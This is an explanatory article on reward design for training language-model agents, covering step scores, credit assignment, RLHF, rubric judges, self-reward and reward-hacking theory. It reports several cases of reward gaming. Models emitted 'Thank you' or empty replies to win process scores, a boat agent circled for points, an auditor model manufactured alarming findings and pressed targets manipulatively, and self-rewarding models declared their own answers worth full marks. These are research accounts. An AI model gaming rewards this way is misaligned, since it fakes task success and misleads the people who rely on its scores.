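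When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed within 25 training steps. By training step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. The process reward model had given high scores to steps that planned an approach, and a few high scores can outweigh an error. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.9 add up to 2.2 even though one step is wrong. The models learned to plan without solving the problem, much as the bicycle agent learned to move towards its goal without reaching it.

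Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the lowest score still to come, which is −0.5 at the start of this example. Training with step scores then took about 30% as many training steps as training with final-answer rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. For the 7-billion-parameter maths model, the best averages over the five benchmarks were close, at 49.3 with step scores and 48.3 with final-answer rewards.

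Training on step scores alone still led to reward hacking in every experiment, though it began later. In one run, accuracy dropped sharply from training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The model had started to produce replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model, which read each solution from left to right, gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed.

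Adding the correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Almost all of the mixture's lead comes from one benchmark of 40 contest problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0, compared with 45.4 for step scores and 45.3 for final answers. The mixture also came first on the other two models, by two to four points, so it probably helps. However, faster learning is the clearer benefit of step scores.

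### Which tool call deserves the credit?

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Agents that use tools have much longer episodes than models that answer maths questions. A maths answer typically runs from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while agents in one set-up for repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Under GRPO, if a bad tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as the bad call.

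One way to find out what an action contributed is to go back to the moment before it and try again. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does something like this for maths. The model completes a half-finished solution several times. If six in ten completions succeed from just before a step, but only one in ten from just after it, the step probably did harm. The extra completions take a lot of computing power.

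When an agent uses tools, replaying the text is not enough, because it does not restore files, web pages and other hidden parts of the environment that may have changed. Zhang proves that, unless these are restored, the same record of text, actions and scores can fit both an action that raised the chance of success and one that lowered it. Learned critics that score single actions may still be useful, but their scores are predictions of an action's effect, not measurements of it. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that one such critic raised agents' success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

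Search agents are a convenient test case because the final answer is easy to check and useful searches return evidence for it. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to build a potential. After each search, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer given everything retrieved so far. The reward for that turn is proportional to the change in the logarithm of this probability. If a search raises the probability from 1% to 20%, the logarithm rises by about 3.0. An irrelevant search gets a reward near zero, and a misleading one that halves the probability lowers the logarithm by about 0.7.

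These rewards leave the best policy unchanged because they are differences in potential, with γ equal to 1 and the final potential set to zero. Xie and colleagues update the frozen copy from time to time, which changes the potential used in later attempts.

Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks. With the new reward, it gave exactly the right answer 41.7% of the time. PPO with a reward for the final answer alone reached 37.3%, and GRPO, which collapsed during training, reached 28.5%. But PPO with a cruder turn-by-turn reward for using the search tool correctly reached only 29.5%, so more frequent rewards can be worse than a single reward at the end. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* had reported clear gains from turn-level rewards. According to Xie and colleagues, the earlier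 GRPO version of this approach was designed for a single tool call and works less well with several.

Which steps receive credit matters, as well as how much credit there is. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The agent has to identify the king, his father and the father's dynasty. In one case, a search found evidence for the king and the dynasty but not for the link between father and son. A wrong final answer would score zero, as if the agent had found nothing.

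Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to search for answers to 14,000 questions whose supporting passages were known. They gave credit for the share of those passages that each search found for the first time. With final-answer rewards alone, the model averaged 51.3 across seven benchmarks on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The average rose to 52.6 when they added the credit to the score of the whole attempt, and to 54.3 when they assigned it to the search that had found the evidence. When they shuffled the same amounts of credit among searches from different attempts, the average fell to 52.2, so most of the gain depended on crediting the right search.

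The credit also helps when attempts at a question have different final scores. When Huang and colleagues gave it only where all attempts had the same final score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, they lost 2.3 of the 3.1 points they had gained. They also tried a stricter rule that withheld credit for the dynasty until the agent had found the father. With credit assigned to single queries, this rule scored 53.0, lower than the simpler one. The better-trained agent mainly found more evidence, and it did not answer consistently better when given the same amount.

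Rewarding the number of searches is riskier, since an agent can always make pointless ones. *LexiHorizon* (2026) limits this risk with a bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward per tool call, up to 15% after 30 calls. A worthless answer therefore earns no bonus, however many searches the agent made. Penalizing searches can make an agent search too little. In the *AdaSearch* (2025) experiments, simple shaping generally lowered accuracy, and shaped rewards often reduced searching regardless of how hard the question was.

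### Exact answers or partial credit?

Developers can also keep a single reward at the end and make it less strict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of scoring the final answer. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The first reward was 1 for an exact match with a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second was the F1 score, so an answer of "12 May 1990" would earn two thirds of a point if the correct date was 12 May 1991. The third also used F1, but gave 0.1 to a completely wrong answer in the correct format.

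Jayadas and colleagues trained the model three times with each reward, changing only the random seed, which controlled the order of the questions and the sampling of the model's answers. All nine runs used GRPO with five attempts per question and trained on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four linked facts to answer. The researchers tested the models on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training. Before training, the model got an average of 9.2% exactly right.

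| Reward | Exact matches within 180 training steps, for each seed | Average | Attempts without a usable answer | Searches per question, start and end of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1%, 26.4%, 24.9% | 27.1% | 22.8% | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| Partial credit | 31.3%, 28.3%, 31.8% | 30.5% | 12.7% | 6.6 → 3.4 |
| Partial credit and format | 32.2%, 29.2%, 30.8% | 30.7% | 5.0% | 6.5 → 4.3 |

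All three rewards worked, but the exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though exact matches were what the test measured. Its results also varied most between seeds, by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for partial credit and 3.0 for partial credit with the format rule. In one partial-credit run, however, test accuracy fell sharply between steps 130 and 190 before recovering.

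When they finished, the models trained on exact matches answered no worse than the others. On questions that needed several facts, they were correct in 38.6% of completed attempts with two searches, compared with 37.8% and 34.1% for the others. But they more often ran out of turns or stopped without a usable answer, as the fourth column shows for these questions. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt acted as a hidden penalty on long searches. An attempt that hit the limit scored zero. A shorter attempt with a roughly right answer scored more than zero under partial credit, but under exact matching, finishing with a wrong answer scored no higher than not finishing.

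They also suspect that the exact-match reward too often gave all five attempts in a group the same score. They did not record how often this happened, but early in training fewer than 5% of attempts were exact matches. At that rate, at least 77% of groups would contain no success. A larger group might therefore have helped as much as a more generous reward.

The exact-match reward came last with all three seeds, but chance could also produce that result. If the rewards made no difference, the exact-match reward would come last all three times in one of every 27 such experiments, and any one of the three rewards would do so in one of every nine. Jayadas and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same test questions they used to report its score, which inflates all the results. In the longest run, the exact-match reward caught up late, so it may simply have been slower.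 It reached 31.8% after 310 steps, ahead of partial credit with the format rule (30.9%) but behind plain partial credit (35.2%, the best result in the study).

Results at other model sizes are mixed. Jayadas and colleagues cite one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which partial credit also did better than exact matching. In another experiment they cite, with models of 3 billion parameters and more, partial credit did worse because the agents stopped giving final answers. Adding a penalty solved that problem. It's not yet clear why only some runs fail this way.

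Training scores were a poor guide to which reward worked best. In the longest runs, partial credit with the format rule produced the highest peak training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. The 0.1 points for well-formed wrong answers raised the score without making the answers correct.

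## How is a reward built for a task that no program can check?

People can often tell which of two explanations is clearer, even though no program could decide this. But people are too slow to mark the millions of answers a training run can produce. For open-ended tasks, developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, or write down their standards in advance, and use software to apply them to the answers people don't mark.

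### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it much easier to say which of two simulated robots walks better than to give one robot's walk a score out of ten. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues built a reward from such comparisons. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or said they couldn't compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that people couldn't compare. They trained a reward model to predict the remaining judgments and used its score as the agent's reward. Agents learned to play Atari games this way without access to the game's own score.

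The prediction follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one will beat the other. A gap of 1 in reward score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

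The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives this loss in full. If the person picks the answer that scored 2, the penalty is 0.31 and the update slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the person picks the other answer, the penalty is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap almost three times as strongly.

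Over many comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores settles where the predicted split in people's preferences matches the real one. The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one answer, which can be very different from how much the choice matters. If 99 people in 100 reject an answer because of an obvious typo, the gap is about 4.6. If only 60 in 100 reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the gap is about 0.4. An agent trained on these scores gains far more reward from fixing the typo than from correcting the dose.

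Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this method to language models, and developers have used it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training then raises this number minus a penalty for drift:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In this formula π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under π₀ loses 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text that people compared. On less similar text, the reward model's score is an extrapolation, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. This is why DeepSeek used learned reward models only briefly in R1.

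### Borrowing the standard from a good answer

A reward model has to infer what people liked from their choices. If developers already have a good answer to each question, they can instead score new answers against that answer. Jiang and colleagues did this for open-ended instructions without a model to judge the answers during training.

Before training, a language model lists the key points of the example answer and picks out keywords of one or two words for each. The keywords make up about 15% of the example on average. During training, a program looks for each key point's keywords in the agent's answer and finds the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this sequence by the number of keywords in whichever text has more of them, counting repeats. The content reward is the average of these scores over all key points.

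For a question about treating a minor burn, the example answer might say to hold the burn under cool water for 20 minutes, avoid ice and put on a loose dressing. The keywords might be "cool water", "20 minutes", "ice" and "loose dressing". An answer with all of them except "ice", in the right order, scores 3/4. The same answer scores 2/4 if it mentions the dressing first. Repetition doesn't help, since an answer that only says "cool water" eight times scores 1/8. But an answer that calls cool water useless even after 20 minutes and recommends ice followed by a loose dressing scores 1 because it contains every keyword in order. A correct answer in different words may score close to zero. Jiang and colleagues reduce this last problem by using three example answers and taking the best match for each key point.

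The other half of the reward is for style. The language model writes short programs that check features of the example, such as length and formatting, and gives each check a weight. Jiang and colleagues also score the example answers and throw out cases where both halves of the reward fall below 0.7. Applying the finished checks adds only 0.71% to the computation needed for training with random rewards.

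The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions for two Qwen2.5 base models. All the reinforcement learning runs used 10,000 instructions.

| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers to the same 10,000 instructions | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating answers to 100,000 instructions | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reward for word overlap with the example | 23.8 | 31.6 |
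| Reward from a judge model with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward from a learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Reward for keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The keyword reward did much better than plain word overlap, which also gives credit for unimportant words. For both models, at least 70% of the keyword reward's average lead over the learned reward model came from IFEval and FollowBench, two benchmarks that test whether an answer obeys explicit constraints. Programs that check length and format are well suited to teaching this. On the other three benchmarks, which compare or grade answers for general quality, the lead was at most 1.6 points.

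The result also says little about what rubrics can do today. The judge that applied them was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

### Writing the standard down

A rubric replaces the example answer with a list of criteria. For the burn question, a developer might give 3 points for advising cool running water, 1 for warning against ice, and 2 for explaining which burns need a doctor. A judge model marks whether the agent's answer meets each criterion. An answer that leaves out only the warning about ice gets 5 of the 6 points, a reward of 0.83.

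The judge can recognise good advice in unfamiliar words, and should notice when an answer mentions cool water only to dismiss it. People can also read a rubric and argue about it, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. But only the listed criteria affect the score, so an answer that adds a dangerous home remedy still scores 0.83 unless a criterion covers it.

Different judges can also score the same work differently. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models with different trained characters score the same stories. The scores varied with the judge's character, although judges gave only slightly higher scores to stories from their own character or model family. A developer who changes the judge may therefore change the reward even if the rubric stays the same.

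### One full loop: building web applications

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a much more elaborate rubric system at Inclusion AI, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, and describe it in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*. The agent receives a request such as "build a poker hand trainer" and writes a complete, interactive web page. Many different pages could satisfy the request, and a page can fail in very different ways, from code that never loads to a score counter that adds incorrectly.

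Before the agent writes anything, a language model rewrites the request to resolve ambiguities that would otherwise lead different attempts to solve different problems. It then breaks the rewritten request into separate requirements, and the rubric may contain only requirements that the rewritten text supports. The agent sees the same text, which should prevent the rubric from requiring unstated details, a problem with some SWE-Bench Pro tests.

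The agent, Ling-3.0-Flash, writes eight applications for each request. Each application then has to pass three validity gates:

1. If a program cannot extract a web page from the output, the reward is 0.
2. If the source code has serious errors, the reward is also 0.
3. If the code looks valid but would not run properly, the reward is 0.1.

An application that passes all three gets a reward based on the rubric:

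R = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P)

P is the sum of the penalties for all unmet requirements, capped just below 1. The cap keeps the reward for any working application above 0.2, so a poor application that runs always scores higher than one that doesn't. Each penalty depends on the type of requirement and the severity of the fault.

| Type of requirement | Feature missing | Feature present but unusable or wrong | Small defect |
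|---|---|---|---|
| Core part of the application | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visible effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Jin and colleagues work through a poker trainer with 17 requirements. The application deals five cards, asks the player to name the hand and tracks accuracy. In their constructed example, the code counts a question as answered only when the answer is right, so accuracy reads 100% after one correct answer, however many mistakes came before. The calculation is wrong, so P is 0.12 and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.88, or 0.904. If the menu for choosing a difficulty level, a core requirement, were also missing, P would rise to 0.47 and the reward would fall to 0.624.

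The penalties for three missing core features total 1.05, which exceeds the cap, so an application missing six scores the same as one missing three. The reward therefore no longer distinguishes between very poor applications.

### Pointing the update at the faulty code

In a web page of several thousand tokens, most of the code is unrelated to a particular fault, but GRPO alone would reward or penalize all of it equally. Jin and colleagues therefore ask the judge to quote the code responsible for each failure. A program finds the quoted lines in the page, then adds connected regions such as the function that contains them and other code that uses the same variables.

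The weight on each part of the code depends on whether the application did better or worse than the average of its group. If it did worse, the quoted code gets a weight of 3.0, the connected code 1.5 and everything else 1.0. For example, if the other seven poker trainers are flawless, the application with the accuracy bug has an advantage of −2.65, and the update pushes against the faulty lines with a strength of about −7.9.

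If the application did better than average, tripling the weight would reinforce the bug. The faulty and connected regions therefore keep a weight of 1.0, while the rest of the code gets 1.2. With an advantage of +1, the update still makes the buggy lines more likely, but by less than the rest of the code. A bug that most attempts share, or that appears in the best attempt in a weak group, can therefore persist for some time.

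### What the web-application system achieved

Before reinforcement learning, Jin and colleagues trained the model to imitate applications that stronger models had written for 55,000 requests. They then chose 3,626 of these requests for reinforcement learning. The table shows the average pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive applications.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.05% |
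| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| Imitation, then a reward of 1 if every requirement is met and 0 otherwise | 27.00% |
| Imitation, then the graded reward | 33.00% |
| The graded reward, with faulty code penalized in every application | 37.00% |
| The graded reward, with weights that depend on the group average | 41.25% |

The full system gained 14.4 percentage points over imitation. On ArtifactsBench, which uses different tasks and scoring, its score rose 4.48 points to 76.19. Scores for code editing, instruction following and contest maths held steady or rose slightly. But the score for tools, one of MiniAppBench's six categories, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%.

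The all-or-nothing reward produced almost no improvement. If an application has 17 requirements and an independent 70% chance of meeting each, it meets them all about once in 430 attempts. About 98% of groups of eight attempts would then contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the all-or-nothing reward, though, because Jin and colleagues chose requests partly for producing different levels of partial success.

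The weights on faulty code brought the largest single gain in reinforcement learning, 8.25 points. Part of that gain could come from larger updates rather than better-directed ones, since the weights increase an update's total size as well as changing its direction. Each pass rate averages eight evaluation runs, but the paper lists only one random training seed, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

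Most of the assessment comes from a model. People wrote the principles for building rubrics, defined the severity levels and set the penalties. A language model applies the principles to each request, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then looks for errors, rates their severity and quotes the code responsible. Claude reads the code but never opens the application in a browser, so even its verdict on the gate for whether an application runs is a prediction. Code that looks right to a careful reader but fails when someone clicks a button could pass every gate.

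The automatic labels can also be odd. In the poker example, the model labeled the difficulty menu a core part but the five playing cards a rule. Leaving out the menu would lower the score by 0.35 under its own criterion, while leaving out the cards would lower it by only 0.25.

The benchmarks partly guard against these errors because their scores do not come from the training reward. However, MiniAppBench shares three authors with the training system, so the smaller gain on ArtifactsBench is more independent evidence that the applications improved.

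### Comparing attempts directly

Judges can also compare two outputs side by side, as people do when they supply data for a reward model. This avoids having to decide what separates a 7 from an 8. Four answers to a question make six pairs. If the judge ranks them consistently, the answers win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons, which gives rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The number of comparisons grows quickly, to 28 for eight answers and 120 for 16. Comparing every answer with one fixed reference takes only one comparison per answer.

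In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) based the reward on comparisons after two other rewards had failed. They trained an auditor, a language model that questions another model to find out whether it behaves in harmful or unintended ways. Anthropic and other developers use such auditors before they release a model. Auditing is hard to score because an alarming answer may reveal a real problem or only show that the auditor pushed the other model into saying something strange.

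Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to audit other models. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings about production models were, using a score based on Petri, an open-source auditing tool. They also tried a reward of 1 or 0 on targets whose instructions contained a planted hidden behaviour. Both rewards scored each investigation on its own, and the auditor exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it hadn't established. It often pressed targets to confess under the concern score, and its questioning became aggressive and manipulative under the 1-or-0 reward.

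In the new design, a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. An auditor could no longer gain by drawing a target with more alarming answers, because its rival faced the same one. But if every target had a planted behaviour, an auditor that always reported a problem would never raise a false alarm. The best configuration therefore used targets without a planted behaviour for half of each batch, a mixture Rosu and Wang found necessary to keep false alarms rare.

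After three passes through the training data, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score, which measures how natural the test situations are, rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6, even though the training didn't reward realism separately. The auditor also did well on AuditBench, a harder set of targets whose hidden behaviours came from further training rather than from instructions.

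Rosu and Wang then summarised 81,000 transcripts and grouped them by strategy. The best auditor had moved towards controlled experiments, varying the wording and the scenario to see how the target's answers changed rather than pressing for a confession. This shift is stronger evidence of better auditing than the scores alone, because scores had also risen under the two failed rewards, for behaviour that nobody wanted.

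The researchers planted the hidden behaviours in the auditing task, so they knew what a correct report should contain. In most open-ended tasks, such as writing a research proposal or giving advice, the judge would have no such answer to check against.

### When the model sets its own reward

All of these methods tie the reward to something the agent doesn't produce: people's choices, an example answer, a written list or a planted fact. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows what can happen when the reward isn't tied to anything outside the agent.

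Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. The model answered each prompt 16 times. After each answer, a follow-up message asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give, without providing any criteria. GRPO used this number as the reward. In half of the runs, the message told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the message only asked for a reward for the answer. The model got a separate reward for replying with a valid number, regardless of how high it was.

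Zhong ran the experiment 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and each run produced a somewhat different model. Some models claimed human-like feelings or expressed bliss and love for the universe. One took on the persona of a loyal party member, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. At least one learned to describe its answer as a complete draft worth full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

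The GRPO formula helps explain how small accidents could grow into such differences. Before training, the model already rated itself highly. In one test it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of these were 9s. If it rates 15 answers at 9 and one at 8, the answer rated 8 gets an advantage of −3.87. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, the advantage would be the same if that answer were rated 0. An arbitrary one-point difference can therefore change the model as much as a serious mistake would, and the changed model then rates the next answers.

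Zhong calls the experiment "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. The model is very small, and the prompts are likely to elicit talk about feelings and identity, so the particular personas may not appear elsewhere. The claims of consciousness are especially hard to interpret because many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question. The experiment gives stronger evidence that an unanchored reward can produce almost any result than that it tends to produce a particular character.

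The same kind of loop also causes trouble on problems that have right answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines models that learn from rewards based on their own answers. When such a model is confidently wrong, it may reward its mistake highly, which makes the mistake more likely and the model more confident.

Using several different models can weaken the loop. In *Co-RL*, Li (2026) trained models that shared no parameters and received rewards derived from one another's answers. Li varied the model families and sizes and rephrased the training questions so that the models would make fewer of the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 21.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is still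 wrong 30% of the time.

Li's method, which uses no answer key, raised average scores by 3.0 to 8.6% on seven text benchmarks and matched or beat training with correct answers. These were reasoning tasks, where models that reason differently are likely to agree only when they are right. On matters of taste, they may agree only because they share a preference.

### What each part buys, and what it opens up

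Each addition gives the reward more information about what people want, but most also create a new weakness that an agent can exploit. The last column below lists weaknesses that follow from the designs. Only some of these weaknesses have appeared in the experiments described here.

| Added part | What it buys | What an agent could now exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | A score for millions of outputs from a limited number of human choices | Outputs unlike those people compared, and features that please at a glance |
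| Keywords and style checks from an example | Cheap scoring, with no judge model in training | The right words in false statements |
| Rubric and judge model | Credit for good answers in unfamiliar forms | Anything the rubric omits, and the judge's preferences |
| Validity gates | Little or no reward for attractive work that fails basic checks | Errors in the gates, such as broken code that looks as if it runs |
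| Tracing faults to regions of code | Stronger correction where the fault lies | Faults that the judge misses or can't locate, which escape the extra weight |
| Pairwise comparison | Distinctions between attempts that would get the same single score | Persuasive presentation, and weak rivals that are easy to beat |
| Harmless targets among the planted ones | A cost for false alarms | Accidental clues to which targets are harmless |
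| Rewards from other models | Fewer mistakes that a model confirms for itself | Mistakes and tastes that the models share |

These weaknesses differ in how easily they can be repaired. If an agent games a rubric, a developer can read the list, find the gap and add a criterion before the next run. Rosu and Wang could fix the false alarms by adding harmless targets because they understood which strategy the old targets had favoured. A learned reward model has no list to edit, so its developer has to find examples of the fault, collect new comparisons and retrain it. By then the agent may have learned to produce outputs that the new comparisons don't cover.

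## Why do agents score well without doing the task?

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as an immediate and exact reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

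The agent had learned its reward well, because circling in the lagoon earned more points than racing. A better training method or a more exact count of points would only have made it circle more reliably. Among people trying to win, a higher score probably goes with more progress around the course, but training reinforces any behaviour that scores, including behaviour no racer would consider. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, where this agent's score would have looked like a success.

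DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, like the one that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. The points weren't based on a difference in potential between states, so they changed which policy was best.

### When can a proxy never mislead?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can raise a proxy reward without any risk of lowering the true one. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

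J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Here J is a policy's average return under each reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, so improving the proxy score can never make the agent worse.

A proxy can meet this standard by giving every policy the same score, in which case the agent learns nothing, or by ranking all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only two ways if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses its actions with some probability. Language models normally work like this, since they sample each token.

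An example with three simple policies shows why, using the same structure as one in the paper but invented numbers. An agent can answer a question correctly, admit that it doesn't know, or answer wrongly. The user values these at 10, 6 and 0, but a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

| Policy | True value | Reward from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 10 | 1 |
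| Always admits that it doesn't know | 6 | 0 |
| Always answers wrongly | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses, and is right one time in five | 2 | 0.2 |

Among the first three policies, the verifier never rewards a worse policy more than a better one. But the guessing policy, which mixes the first and the third, earns more reward than the honest policy (0.2 against 0) even though it is worth much less to the user (2 against 6).

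Partial credit for honesty ensures that the verifier ranks agents correctly only if the credit is exactly 0.6, which makes the proxy equal to the true reward divided by ten. If the verifier gave 0.5 for an admission, an agent that guessed with 55% accuracy would score higher than the honest agent, though its true value would be 5.5 and the honest agent's would be 6. If the verifier gave 0.7, an agent with 65% accuracy would score lower than the honest agent, though its true value would be higher, at 6.5.

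The general proof uses the same kind of trade. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. A stochastic policy can change its probabilities slightly to get a little more of one outcome and a little less of another. Unless two reward functions weigh outcomes against each other in exactly the same way, some trade of this kind will raise the policy's value under one and lower it under the other.

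### What the theorem leaves open

Restricting the agent to fewer policies helps only if it removes these small trades. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best possible score, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A developer therefore can't avoid this result by training the agent until it is almost perfect on the proxy.

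If the set of policies is finite, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided the policies don't all lie on one line when plotted by how often each takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the second theorem. For infinite sets that don't allow every small trade, such a proxy may or may not exist, and Skalse and colleagues give no complete rule for when it does.

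Even for a finite set, the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so the developer's own proxy may still be unsafe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would value twice as much. In this example, the designer can safely leave rooms out of the reward only if their combined value to the owner is no more than that of any single room included.

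The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable if it could mislead at all, regardless of how likely that is or how much harm it would do. Even harmless reversals count. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would get a low proxy score and a high true one, but nobody needs to worry that training will produce it.

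A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), is closer to ordinary usage. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The boat race probably fits this description. When people race normally, points correlate with progress, but the circling agent does worse at racing than they do. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) therefore recommends pursuing the proxy while staying close to the reference behaviour.

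### How far can training follow a learned reward?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a language model moves away from its starting point during training. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained language models to score well on the smaller reward models. They used the large model's score, which was never used directly in training, as the measure of true quality.

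Their measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

The KL divergence is the logarithm from the drift penalty in RLHF, averaged over the trained model's answers, where π₀ is again the starting model. If the KL divergence is 100 for answers of 200 tokens, it averages 0.5 per token. This means the trained model typically makes each token in its answers about 1.65 times as likely as the starting model would.

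For reinforcement learning, true quality followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in true quality over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
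|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 (the peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | about 0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.33 |

The gain peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = α/β, so the model is back to its original quality at about 2.7 times the peak distance, whatever the constants are. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watches only the training reward won't see the decline.

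Gao and colleagues call this decline overoptimisation. Larger reward models had a lower β, which makes the peak later and higher. If β fell from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example, the peak would move from a distance of 10.3 to 20.1, and the gain at the peak would rise from 3.1 to 5.0. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

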